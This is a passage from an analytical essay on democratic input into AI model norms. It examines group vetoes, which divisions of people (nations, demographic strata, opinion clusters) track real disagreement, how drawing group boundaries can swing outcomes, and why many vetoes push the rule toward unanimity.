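Defenders can reply that the veto core does create a right, and that any community can use it without asking for recognition. If people's rankings are public, a community that makes up 30% of the voters can prove that it should have been able to block a winning option by pointing to the options that all its members preferred. Chooi and colleagues give an efficient way to check this for every possible coalition at once. The Community Notes model has no equivalent, since a statement's intercept depends on everyone's votes together and no group can point to a veto that the software failed to apply.

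A convener could also protect certain interests before any vote, for example by ruling out norms that permit racial abuse. This would help small communities more than a veto over two options in ten. The convener would again have to decide whose interests deserve a special rule, but only for a few serious harms.

People may also feel represented without belonging to a recognised group. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat 2024), an MIT master's thesis, reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative American sample. Participants saw one of three kinds of summary of an online discussion and judged how well it represented their concerns. The first kind was based on Polis's clusters. The second used a method from social choice theory, the study of voting rules, to select comments that covered all perspectives. The third used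 comments that didn't contradict each other within a perspective. The social-choice summary consistently did better than the one from Polis.

This is useful evidence from real people that they can feel heard without clusters, but not that they would accept a decision. A summary can include a comment for each side, whereas a developer setting a norm often has to choose between them. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a related method, in which a language model writes a short list of statements representing a population. In its test, 84 of 100 participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally, compared with 78 for a simpler method. A developer could use such a list to offer several styles of humour and let users choose, but would still have to pick one statement for a norm on whether a model should help someone build a weapon.

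## Which division follows real disagreement about AI

Designs without fixed groups let people act together whenever they agree. A fixed list of groups gives a minority similar protection only if the boundaries separate the people who disagree. If a norm's opponents are spread evenly across the groups, its supporters outvote them in every group, and none uses its veto.

### Measuring how well a division fits

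Suppose 200 people in two equally large countries vote on the norm "An AI model should tell parents if their teenager asks it about drugs".

| | Parents | Not parents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 63 of 70 (90%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Country B | 44 of 50 (88%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |
| Total | 107 of 120 (89%) | 17 of 80 (21%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |

The two countries' averages differ by 16 percentage points, but most of the disagreement is inside each country. To put a number on this, count agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0. The variance of the votes (their average squared distance from the overall average) then splits exactly into two parts:

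total variance = Σ wⱼ(mⱼ − m)² + Σ wⱼvⱼ

Here wⱼ is group j's share of the people, mⱼ is its average vote, vⱼ is the variance inside it, and m is the overall average. The first sum is the variation between groups and the second is the variation within them. In the example, the total is 0.236. The variation between countries is 0.08² = 0.0064, or 3% of the total, while the variation between parents and people without children is 47%. A majority in each country supports the norm, so giving each country a veto wouldn't stop it, even though almost four fifths of people without children reject it.

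The between-group share can mislead when a group is small. If 2% of a population gives a norm 10% support and everyone else gives it 70%, the share is again only about 3%, even though a veto should protect this kind of minority. The share can also be high by chance when there are many groups. Sorting 1,000 people at random into 500 pairs, for example, puts about half of the variation between the pairs. A fair test therefore compares each division with random groups of the same sizes and also reports support in the group that likes the norm least.

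### Nations and cultural regions

In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, the polling company Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. But regional averages don't show how divided each country is, and an excited person and a nervous one may want the same rule on AI medical advice.

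The best-known attempt to map moral views about machines is the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in 2018. They used a website to ask volunteers who a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. When they grouped 130 countries by their average preferences, they found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The clusters differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. Eastern countries, for example, had a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old. A norm of saving the larger number might therefore well have passed in all three. Because the clustering used national averages, it left out disagreement within countries.

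*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) measures disagreement among citizens, though about politics in general and not about AI. It combines nine international survey programmes with 23 national election studies and places 1.14 million people on four scales. The shares below allow for survey error, which would otherwise be counted as disagreement.

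| Scale | Variation between countries | Variation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left–right | 12% | 88% |
| Social liberalism | 24% | 76% |
| Anti-elite sentiment | 25% | 75% |
| Democratic commitment | 42% | 58% |

On this evidence, national groupings are clearly not arbitrary, but on every scale most of the disagreement is between people in the same country. How well a national majority represents its people also varies. Israel and South Korea have almost the same average on social liberalism, yet Israeli opinion is more than two and a half times as widely spread. A norm that suits the typical South Korean probably suits most South Koreans, but it could leave many Israelis on both sides unhappy.

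Countries are also divided over different issues. Iraq looks fairly united on social and economic questions but is among the most divided countries on anti-elite sentiment. If the organizers of a consultation asked Iraqis only about family and religion, they could conclude that one national vote was enough and miss a split over whether AI models should defer to official sources.

Even so, nations separate people better than the usual demographic groupings do. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares several divisions of the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of beliefs, across 59 countries. It measures how differently groups distribute their answers, where 0 means identical distributions. The average was 0.478 for countries, against 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. This is consistent with the results of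 Ibrahim and colleagues, since countries can be the best of several weak dividers. The evidence is also about values in general, and the study's main set of 160 questions includes none on perceptions of science and technology, because no question on that subject was common to all 59 countries.

National differences are also stable over time. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes two main axes on which societies differ in the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security and conformity to autonomy and self-expression. Together they explain about 71% of the variation between societies, and they correlate above 0.9 from one survey wave to the next. A convener who lists nations would rarely have to revise the list because public values had changed.

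*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these axes still separate countries when people judge what an AI model writes. The study had 15,000 participants, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four responses to each. For most requests, two of the responses were at opposite ends of one of the axes, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

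Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but the countries looked much alike, and the axes did not explain differences between them. This is the most direct evidence against using nations as the groups for AI norms, because Zhang and colleagues mainly tested values on which countries usually differ most. However, they suspect that the countries looked similar because the requests were everyday and non-political. A norm on blasphemy might divide Brazil from France far more than a request for productivity tips would. Each person also judged only about seven sets of responses per axis, so some of the spread within countries is chance. Finally, participants were choosing answers they liked, not deciding whether to accept a rule for everyone.

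### Demographic strata

Gaps between demographic groups are small nearly everywhere. The largest typical gap Ibrahim and colleagues found was on social liberalism, where people over 65 were 0.29 standard deviations more conservative than people under 30. If the two age groups were the same size and opinions within each varied as much as usual, this gap would account for about 3% of the variation among their members. On the same basis, before any correction for survey error, differences between countries account for 16%.

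These gaps often point in opposite directions in different countries. Young women are more socially liberal than young men in most countries, but more conservative in 26 of 123, including Denmark and the United Kingdom. A worldwide stratum of women under 30 would combine national groups that are more liberal than their male peers with others that are more conservative. Income is the main exception, since higher earners are further to the economic right in 91% of the countries with data.

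American results are a poor guide to other countries because the United States has the largest urban-rural gap in social liberalism of the 125 countries measured. A convener who has tested strata only on Americans, as Konya's team did in its first trial, could easily overestimate how well they would work elsewhere.

Work on individual judgements of text is even less encouraging. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) gathered 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people who had judged texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety. The safety ratings are the closest to AI norms because they cover conversations between humans and AI systems, 350 of which were rated by 104 people. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's ratings, either from the text alone or from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education.

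When the training data included a person's other ratings, the four attributes improved the model's predictions a little, but an identification number for that person improved them much more. For people who weren't in the training data, the attributes added almost nothing. The earlier gain came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so the attributes had helped by identifying individuals.

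Predicting individuals' views is hard, and groups can differ on average even when the attributes fail to do it. The data also lacked religion and party, which might have been better predictors. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a stratum's majority usually represents its members. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a separate study in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. That fits the earlier American trial, where support for the medical policy was lower among people worried about AI than in any demographic stratum.

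Based on this kind of evidence, Wu and Bodhwani sensibly recommend using attributes to define a population and to check who is missing from a sample. They advise against assuming that a group has one characteristic viewpoint.

### Opinion clusters beyond the original vote

Opinion clusters will nearly always follow disagreement more closely than other divisions if researchers test them on the votes that formed them, because the software groups people to keep variation within clusters small. In a fair test, researchers form the clusters from votes on some statements and measure disagreement on others. Clusters can pass this test only if people's opinions on different subjects are correlated.

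Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes*, illustrate this with eight people and three yes-or-no questions. If the answers are unrelated, each person can hold a different combination of views. If the answers line up perfectly, the people form two groups of four, and a fourth question that also lines up leaves those groups intact. They measured how much a person's view on one topic reveals about their views on all the others, and found that it has risen consistently in American election surveys and that party identification has become more important.

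Clusters can also match a division that people already recognise. Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, linked 2,714 respondents in the 2016 American election study into a network, based on how similarly they had answered eight questions on issues including abortion, guns and welfare. An algorithm first separated just 41 people from everyone else. The researchers ran it again on the rest, and it found a larger group, mostly Democrats, and a smaller one, mostly Republicans. These groups matched party lines partly because the researchers had chosen questions that measure political ideology. Under a concurrence rule, someone would have had to decide whether the 41 people in the first split deserved a veto.

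Opinions on different subjects are much less correlated outside the United States. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the correlation between a person's social and economic views is 0.70 in the United States but −0.015 in the median of 83 countries. In Austria it is −0.47, so socially conservative Austrians tend to be on the economic left. Grouping Americans by their views on how an AI model should discuss religion might also predict their views on whether AI companies should compensate displaced workers. The same grouping would predict almost nothing about those views in most countries, and in Austria it might predict the reverse.

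In the 11 countries where social and economic views clearly go together and the surveys measured political interest, the correlation is also stronger among people who are more interested in politics. It is 0.36 among the most interested third and 0.12 among the least interested. Anthropic's Polis participants were Americans who had read about and discussed AI. Their two clusters may therefore carry over to new subjects better than clusters from a less attentive public would, although interest in AI is not quite the same as interest in politics.

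Some publics may not contain clusters. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, preferences in each country had a single peak around the balanced responses. Polis would still have divided each country's respondents into at least two clusters.

There is less evidence on whether clusters last. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Later researchers attributed much of this instability to the imprecision of single questions. Clusters built from many votes should be steadier, though many Polis participants vote on only a small share of the statements. A single consultation can't show whether the same people would still vote together a year later. Until a convener polls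 them again, it should treat a cluster's veto as covering only the norms on that ballot.

### Exposure to harm as a ground for a veto

A group may deserve a veto even if its members disagree with each other. For example, in a country that imprisons people for homosexuality, gay people bear nearly all the risk from the norm "An AI model may guess a person's sexual orientation from their writing". That risk may justify giving them a veto even if half of them and half of everyone else accepted the norm, in which case sexual orientation would explain none of the disagreement.

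A group's history can create a similar claim. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe at the Grand Canyon, for diabetes research. Researchers later also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits and returned the samples. The donors had signed consent forms, but findings about the tribe's ancestry affected members who had never given blood. In such a case, it makes sense to ask the tribe as a whole for consent, however much its members disagree about genetics.

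This argument justifies protecting the group, but it doesn't show that a majority veto is the right protection. If 51% of the gay voters accept the norm on sexual orientation, the other 49% can't block it. The convener could instead let a third of an exposed group block a norm, or rule out the harm before any vote. Both fit the argument better than a majority threshold does, because people need protection from the danger they face whether or not they agree with each other.

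Exposure also needs a test, or any group with a grievance could claim a veto over everything. One possible test is whether the norm would harm the group's members more often or more severely than other people. Researchers can sometimes measure this directly. For example, they found that GPT-4's safeguards failed far more often in Zulu than in English. Such a test would be consistent with Young's limit, that an oppressed group's veto should cover only policies that affect it directly. But it would favour groups that researchers have studied. It is also hard to apply when a norm both protects and endangers members of the same group. If a model had to alert the police whenever a user described domestic violence, some women would be safer and others would face retaliation.

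A group may disagree most with other people about the norms it is most exposed to. Orlikowski and colleagues note that a rater's background seems to have the strongest effect when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic content. Averages over many subjects would hide this effect. Sexual orientation might account for 1% of the variation in views across 100 norms, but 30% on the norm about AI guessing a person's orientation, so researchers should report results for each norm.

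### A study that would compare the divisions

Nobody appears to have compared all the divisions using the same people and the same AI norms. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* comes closest by comparing countries with four kinds of strata on one survey, but it concerns general values and has no opinion clusters.

A better study might recruit 10,000 people in ten countries. Some countries should share a language and others should contain several, so that researchers can separate the effects of nation and language. Participants would vote on the same 60 norms, chosen because they involve real trade-offs, give their demographic details, and say which norms might put them at risk. The researchers would form opinion clusters from 30 of the norms, then compare every division on the other 30, using random groups of the same sizes as a baseline. A year later, the same people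 would vote again. At the roughly $7 per participant that Konya's trial cost, two rounds would cost about $140,000, though the longer ballot would raise the price.

Part of this work could start with existing data. Zhang and colleagues have released a separate set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, with a median of 26 conversations rated per person. A researcher could form clusters from some of the prompts that many people rated and test them on the rest, although these comparisons are also choices between responses, not votes on norms.

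The full study should also list the norms that would pass under each division. If nations, strata and clusters all blocked the same few norms, a convener could choose whichever groups are easiest to identify. If they blocked different norms, the clusters would be worth the extra work of finding them only if they separated people on the 30 unseen norms and still did so a year later. If a small group overwhelmingly rejected a norm that would put it at risk, that would be a reason to protect the group on that norm, even if it voted like everyone else on the other 59.

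## What splitting and merging groups does to the veto

Conveners who agree on what kind of group to count can still disagree about how many to make, and their decisions can reverse a result. A convener who counts languages has to decide whether Croatian and Serbian speakers are one group or two, and one who counts age groups has to choose the age ranges.

Suppose 100 people in three groups vote on the norm "An AI model should alert the police if a user threatens violence", which needs a majority in every group. Group A has 50 people, with 40 in favour. Group B has 30, with 21 in favour, and group C has 20, with 6 in favour. Overall support is 67%.

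| How the convener divides the 100 people | Support in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40 of 50 (80%), 21 of 30 (70%), 6 of 20 (30%) | Fails |
| A; B merged with C | 40 of 50 (80%), 27 of 50 (54%) | Passes |
| Half of C joins A, half joins B | 43 of 60 (72%), 24 of 40 (60%) | Passes |
| A merged with C; B | 46 of 70 (66%), 21 of 30 (70%) | Passes |
| A merged with C; B split in two | 46 of 70 (66%), 4 of 10 (40%), 17 of 20 (85%) | Fails |

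C's 14 opponents can block the norm only while C is a group of its own. A convener who wants the norm to pass can merge C with B, merge it with A, or divide it between them. If C has been merged into A, a convener who wants to stop the norm can look for ten people in B who mostly dislike it and make them a separate group.

Gerrymandering works differently under a concurrence rule than in elections. American mapmakers who want to weaken a minority party often pack its voters into a few districts, which the party wins by huge margins while losing everywhere else. Packing helps a minority under a concurrence rule, because it needs only one group to block a proposal. Someone who wants to weaken the minority would instead crack it, spreading its members across groups where other people outnumber them.

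### Splitting never raises the lowest support

A refinement is a partition made by splitting one or more groups of another partition. Refining a partition provably cannot raise max-min agreement, which is the support for a proposal in the group that likes it least.

First, a group's support is the weighted average of the support in its parts. If a group has n people and x supporters, and its two parts have n₁ and n₂ people and x₁ and x₂ supporters, then

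x/n = (n₁/n)(x₁/n₁) + (n₂/n)(x₂/n₂).

A group's support is the average of its parts' support, weighted by their size. For B, this is ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 85% = 70%. An average can't be lower than all the values in it, so at least one part has support no higher than the whole group had. If the convener splits the group with the lowest support, at least one of its parts therefore has support as low or lower. If the convener splits a different group, the group with the lowest support before the split is unchanged. Either way, the minimum stays the same or falls. The same argument holds for three or more parts.

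A proposal that fails under one partition also fails under any partition that splits its groups further, so rescuing a blocked proposal requires merging groups at some point. Moving people from one group to another is a split followed by a merger. For example, when half of C joins A and half joins B, C first splits into two groups of ten, each with 30% support. Both would block the norm, so it passes only once they have merged with A and B.

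### How many results the boundaries can decide

Suppose every group must contain at least a share s of the population, and a proposal passes only if more than half of each group supports it. Rounding aside, whoever draws the groups can then pass or block any proposal whose overall support p is above 1/2 and at most 1 − s/2.

To pass it, they spread supporters and opponents evenly, so that support is p in every group. Since p is above one half, every group approves.

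To block the proposal, whoever draws the groups can make one group of the minimum size, a share s of the population, and fill half of it with opponents. The other half can be anybody, and everyone else forms a second group. At most half of the first group is in favour, so it blocks the proposal. This requires s/2 of the population to be opponents. Opponents make up 1 − p of the population, so there are enough of them whenever p is at most 1 − s/2.

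Outside these limits, where the group boundaries are drawn doesn't affect the outcome. If p is above 1 − s/2, opponents can't make up half of even the smallest permitted group. If p is 1/2 or less, some group must have support of 1/2 or less, because p is the average across groups.

| Minimum share of the population in each group | Overall support at which boundaries can decide the result |
|---|---|
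| 5% | 50% to 97.5% |
| 10% | 50% to 95% |
| 20% | 50% to 90% |
| 25% | 50% to 87.5% |
| 50% | 50% to 75% |

With 100 people and a minimum group size of 10%, five opponents and five supporters can form a group that blocks a proposal 95 people support. Even under the strictest possible minimum, which allows only two equal groups, whoever divides the population can decide whether a proposal with between 50% and 75% support passes.

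These are limits on what is possible, because the proof assumes that whoever draws the groups knows every vote and can put anyone in any group. Real conveners usually have to divide people along lines they can defend, such as language or age, and they don't know exactly how people will vote. But they can learn a lot from a consultation. Anthropic's team ran pilots before its main vote, and the software in Konya's trial predicted people's votes. A convener could use either kind of information to find the boundary that produces the result they want.

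### When a split changes nothing

Some splits don't change the result. If the convener merges C with A and splits B into two groups of 15, with 11 and 10 members in favour, the norm still passes. And as long as C blocks the norm, splitting A or B can't make it pass.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines veto players as the people or bodies who must all agree before the status quo can change. In his theory, change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as the members of each one become more alike. But a new veto player makes no difference if its position lies among those of the existing ones. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule.

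Suppose a scale runs from 0, where a model refuses all medical questions, to 10, where it answers all of them. The developer's current text is at 10, and each group prefers whichever text is closer to its own position. A group at 8 will accept any new text between 6 and 10. A group at 2 will accept anything from 0 to 10, so the two can agree on any text between 6 and 10. Giving a veto to a third group at 5 doesn't change that range, because the group accepts everything in it. Giving a veto to a group at 9 would halve the range, because that group accepts only texts between 8 and 10.

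The rule holds because each group prefers the text closer to its own position. A group therefore prefers the new text if its position is on the new text's side of the midpoint between the two texts. If the groups at 2 and 8 are both on that side, every position between them is too.

On this scale, splitting the group at 8 into halves at 7 and 9 would make change harder, but splitting the group at 2 into halves at 1 and 3 would not. When there are two issues, a group can make change harder even if its position on each issue is within the range of the others. Suppose one group wants little medical advice and little political humour, and another wants plenty of both. A third group that wants little medical advice and plenty of humour is within their range on each issue, but its combination of positions isn't between theirs, and it can block compromises that both would accept.

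A veto is redundant when it is "absorbed", meaning that other veto holders would already block anything its holder would block. In *The German Constitutional Court as Veto Player*, Hönnige, Engst and colleagues discuss Tsebelis's claim that constitutional courts have a formal veto but are always absorbed in practice. The usual explanation is that the politicians who already have vetoes also choose the judges. A convener could make a similarly empty concession by giving a veto to a group whose views always lie between those of two groups that already have one.

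Polis's group-aware consensus score multiplies together each cluster's support for a statement. If the software divides a cluster into two identical halves, that cluster's support enters the product twice. This could push the statement below a fixed cut-off even though the split revealed no new disagreement.

### What a second veto is worth

Game theorists have studied splitting in weighted voting games, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. Yoram Bachrach and Edith Elkind asked in 2008 how much power a player could gain by dividing its votes between two identities. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) extended that work to merging and to a second measure of power.

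Bachrach and Elkind measured power with the Shapley–Shubik index, in which players join a coalition in random order. A player's power is the chance that its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. When everybody must agree, the last player to arrive is always decisive, so each of n players has a power of 1/n. If one player splits in two, there are n + 1 players, and the two halves together have a power of 2/(n + 1). With three players, splitting raises that player's combined share from 1/3 to 1/2.

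Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting a player in two can multiply its power by at most 2n/(n + 1), whatever the quota. The example with universal consent reaches that limit, so splitting gains a group the most under a concurrence rule, which requires every group's consent.

Splitting increases a group's power when each half receives a full veto. In one of the paper's examples, three players have two votes each and the quota is five of the six votes, so all three must agree. If one player splits into two players with one vote each, the other two need only one of them to reach five votes. Neither half has a veto any more, and their combined power falls from 1/3 to 1/6. A convener could discourage splitting in the same way, by letting the new groups block a proposal only if both reject it.

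Merging has the opposite effect. When every group has a veto, groups never increase their combined power by merging. If two of four groups unite, their combined power falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A group that takes over another gains, since its own power rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the group that disappears loses its entire 1/4, which is more than the other gains. Communities with vetoes therefore have good reason to seek recognition as several groups and resist mergers, so the list of groups will tend to grow.

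The index needs care when applied to AI norms, because a second veto isn't always useful. On a simple yes-or-no vote, two halves of C that always vote alike can block only what C could already block as a whole. A second veto is valuable if groups receive something in return for their consent. Suppose a developer wins each group's agreement by letting it write one clause. C writes one clause out of three as a single group, but two out of four if it splits. Aziz and colleagues had this kind of sharing in mind, since they treat the index as a way to divide a payoff.

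The gains from splitting are limited. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that several large players splitting at once can't raise their combined power above double their share of the votes. Under a concurrence rule, a minimum group size limits splitting more directly. If each group needs at least 10 of the 100 people, C can form at most two groups.

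The difficulty of the calculation offers much less protection. Aziz and colleagues show that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, place the problem in a class that is probably harder. But when Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 players, trying different splits found a profitable one in more than 95% of the games. Where every group has a veto, every split raises the index, so nobody needs to search.

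### A proposal to make 127 states out of one city

*Pack the Union* (2020), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, proposed this kind of manipulation for the United States Constitution. Three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, so 13 of the 50 can stop one. But Congress can admit new states by a simple majority. The note suggested that Congress shrink the federal district to a few central buildings and admit the 127 neighbourhoods of Washington, D.C. as states.

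Dividing Washington, D.C., into 127 new states would bring the total to 177, of which 133 would have to ratify an amendment. The new states would need only six others, so an amendment could pass even if 44 of the present 50 refused. About 700,000 people live in Washington, roughly 0.2% of the country's population.

The note proposed dividing Washington partly because it belongs to no state, so no state would have to consent, and partly because every measurable part of it had voted overwhelmingly for the Democrats in 2016. According to the note, 96 new states would be enough if Democrats had the same majorities in Congress as when they last controlled the government. The new states would help to pass amendments giving citizens equal representation in Congress and electing the president by popular vote. Another amendment would require the states that ratify future amendments to represent most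 Americans, so that nobody could use the same method again. The neighbourhoods would then presumably merge into one state.

In this plan, splitting a group makes a proposal easier to pass, which is impossible under a concurrence rule. The Constitution counts how many states agree and doesn't require all of them, so turning one friendly state into 127 adds votes in favor. If every state had to consent, the same plan could only add vetoes. It would then appeal to people who wanted to prevent amendments, and they would need only one new state that was sure to refuse.

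The note defends its plan as using unfair rules to replace them with fair ones. Dakota Free Press' *Harvard Law Note Proposes 127 New States to Fix Unequal Representation* (2020) objects that the plan pursues equal representation through a falsehood that serves one party. The plan does have precedents. In 1889, Congress turned Dakota Territory into two states instead of one, which gave the area four senators rather than two. Washingtonian (2020) observes that Columbia Heights, one of the 127 neighbourhoods, has over four times as many people as Nevada had when it became a state. It adds that the plan faces a practical obstacle because Washington's residents argue endlessly about where their neighbourhoods begin and end. The number 127 comes from one research institute's list, and a different list would have produced a different number of states.

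### Rules that no boundary can affect

A simpler solution would be a voting rule that gives the same answer wherever the group boundaries are. The economist Christopher Chambers defined this property and called it representative consistency. Suppose we apply a rule within each group, replace every member's vote with their group's result, and then apply the same rule to everyone. The rule has this property if, for every possible partition, the answer matches the one it gives when applied to everyone directly.

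Majority rule fails this test. If the 33 opponents in the vote on alerting the police are grouped with 32 of the supporters, the group rejects the norm by one vote. Voting as a bloc, it then defeats the remaining 35 people by 65 to 35, although 67 of the 100 people favour the norm.

Chambers, in *Consistent representative democracy*, shows that when each person votes for one of a finite list of options, any consistent rule that treats everyone equally and respects unanimous votes lets each person veto certain options. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, examines rules that combine people's rankings into one overall ranking. He proves that with four or more options, no consistent rule can treat all people equally, treat all options equally, and rank one option above another whenever everyone does.

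With two options, Mori finds that only two consistent rules also choose any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. Both are unattractive because each is biased towards one option, which wins if even one person prefers it. Mori notes that such a rule can be read as keeping the status quo unless nobody wants to keep it.

These theorems don't apply directly to a concurrence rule, which requires a majority within each group and unanimity between groups. But the result is the same, because such a rule is completely immune to new boundaries only if the convener requires every member of every group to agree. Then it doesn't matter who is in which group, since one refusal anywhere blocks a norm.

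Immunity to splitting and merging is easier to achieve when the result is a number. Chambers's *An axiomatic theory of political representation* describes consistent rules for people who vote on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest of which is the plain average. If people rate how cautious a model should be, weighting each group's average by its size always gives the overall average, however people are grouped. This would work well for setting a sliding scale, but it gives no group a veto. A convener who wants a veto has to accept that group boundaries matter and control how people draw them.

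### Safeguards against gerrymandering

Fixing the groups before anyone knows the proposals prevents the crudest abuse, in which a convener sees the votes and then chooses the boundaries. This safeguard works better if the same groups must be used for many norms, because someone who creates a small group to stop one norm also gives that group a veto over all the others, including norms they want.

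Drawing the groups' boundaries early doesn't stop a convener who can predict votes from gerrymandering them. The plan for Washington used 2016 election results to forecast votes on amendments that nobody had yet proposed. Whoever writes the proposals can also tailor them to the existing groups, and a list of groups that was fair at first can become outdated. A reasonable compromise is to revise the list at set intervals and apply each revision only to later proposals. If the groups are opinion clusters, the convener can fix only the clustering method in advance, and Gelauff's recount suggests that the method's details matter.

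Letting an independent body draw the boundaries can remove the convener's temptation to choose ones that produce the result it wants. California's redistricting commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party, and a map needs at least three votes from each group. So the commission itself uses a concurrence rule, and somebody else had to choose its groups. Its independence also lasts only as long as others respect it. In November 2025, California's voters replaced the commission's congressional map for the next three elections with one drawn to favour the Democrats, in response to a Republican redrawing in Texas.

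Even an honest body can't make boundaries neutral. In *How to End Gerrymandering for Good*, Eberhard (2017) favours districts with several winners over better mapmaking, partly because voters sort themselves into like-minded areas, which can bias a map whoever draws it. The same thing happens with the 100 voters, where C's 14 opponents have a veto only because they happen to be concentrated in one group, while the 19 opponents in A and B have none.

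Anyone who can see the votes can check whether a blocking group differs from a random one. If a computer repeatedly divides the 100 people at random into groups of 50, 30 and 20, some group will block the norm about 8% of the time. But a random group of 20 will have support as low as C's less than once in 5,000 draws, so C's opposition is very unlikely to be due to chance. This check can't distinguish a real community from 20 people selected because they opposed the norm. To do that, the convener needs a reason for recognising C that doesn't depend on how its members voted.

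Changing the list of groups should be at least as hard as passing a proposal. The plan for Washington exploits the fact that a simple majority in Congress can change which states count towards a three-quarters requirement. GovTrack Insider reports on a proposed constitutional amendment that would narrow the gap between these thresholds by requiring two thirds of both houses to admit a state. That would be a serious hurdle, since Alaska's admission won only 56% in the House.

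Under the US Constitution, Congress can't form a new state from part of an existing one, or merge states, without the consent of the states concerned. A similar rule for AI norms would protect C from a convener who wanted to merge or divide it. But it would do little to stop the number of vetoes from growing, because groups with a veto tend to gain from splitting and would readily agree to it. The other groups should therefore have to consent as well.

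A minimum group size limits gerrymandering only slightly. Raising the minimum from 10% to 25% of the population lowers the highest level of support at which boundaries can still decide the outcome from 95% to 87.5%. It would also eliminate C, which has 20% of the population, because the convener would have to merge it with A or B or divide it between them. The norm would pass in every case. A minimum large enough to restrain the convener therefore removes the veto from many of the minorities the rule is meant to protect.

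The last option is to require a proposal to pass under each of several partitions, for example by language, by age and by opinion cluster. A convener then can't push a norm through by merging its opponents into a larger group under just one partition. If the norm on alerting the police had to pass under each of the first three divisions in the table, it would fail because the first still counts C separately. Requiring a proposal to pass under each partition is less demanding than crossing the partitions, which would give a veto to every combination of language, age and cluster.

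The drawback is that more groups have a veto. Those three divisions contain six different groups instead of three, and the six attributes in Konya's first trial would have given vetoes to 19 strata. This safeguard makes it harder to pass a norm by gerrymandering but easier to block one, because a single unfavourable group in any partition is enough to block it.

A convener could soften the requirement by accepting a norm that passes under two of three partitions. But with the first three partitions in the table, the norm would pass under two and fail under one, so it would be accepted with 14 of C's 20 members still opposed.

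## Why many small groups bring the rule close to unanimity

With enough vetoes, even a popular norm needs nearly everyone's consent. This happens for three separate reasons, some of which a convener can deal with more easily than others.

### More groups, more chances to refuse

Suppose each group accepts a typical norm with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all k groups accept is 0.9ᵏ, which is 59% for 5 groups, 35% for 10 and 12% for 20. If each of the 193 UN members had a veto, the chance would be roughly one in 700 million. Even if each accepted 99% of norms, they would all accept a norm only 14% of the time.

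Governments reach consensus more often than this, partly because diplomats rewrite a text until nobody objects. Groups' decisions are also correlated, since a norm that seems sensible to one group will often seem sensible to others. Suppose four fifths of norms are uncontroversial and the rest are contentious, and each group accepts an uncontroversial norm with probability 0.98 and a contentious one with probability 0.58. A group still accepts 90% of norms on average, but all 5 groups now accept 74% of them, and all 20 accept 53%.

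Almost all of that 53% consists of uncontroversial norms. Five groups would all accept a contentious norm in about 1 of 15 ballots, and 20 groups in about 2 of 100,000. The norms that pass because of correlation are therefore mostly ones that hardly needed a public consultation. On contentious questions, the developer's existing text stays in place.

### Multiplying the groups' support

When a convener multiplies the groups' support together, as Polis does, and keeps the cut-off fixed, each added group raises the support a norm needs. If the cut-off is 0.723 and support is equal in every group, a norm needs about 85% support in each group when there are two groups, 94% when there are five, and 97% when there are ten.

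The figure of 0.723 comes from Anthropic's consultation. Huang and colleagues got it from a ranking rather than fixing it in advance, so with ten clusters it would have fallen along with the scores.

A fixed cut-off that ignores the number of groups would also defeat the purpose of the score. The Computational Democracy Project expects the score to favour options with 70–80% support in every group. If 75% of each group supports an option, its score is 0.56 with two groups, 0.24 with five and 0.06 with ten.

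Ranking avoids this problem but can weaken the veto. Suppose one norm has 75% support in each of ten groups, while another has 95% in nine groups and 10% in the tenth. The first scores 0.056 and the second 0.063, so the norm that one group overwhelmingly rejects ranks higher. With only two groups, a norm with 75% in both would rank far above one with 95% and 10%. Polis forms at most five clusters, which limits both problems. Max-min agreement avoids them, because a norm with 75% support in every group scores 75% however many groups there are.

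### Sampling error

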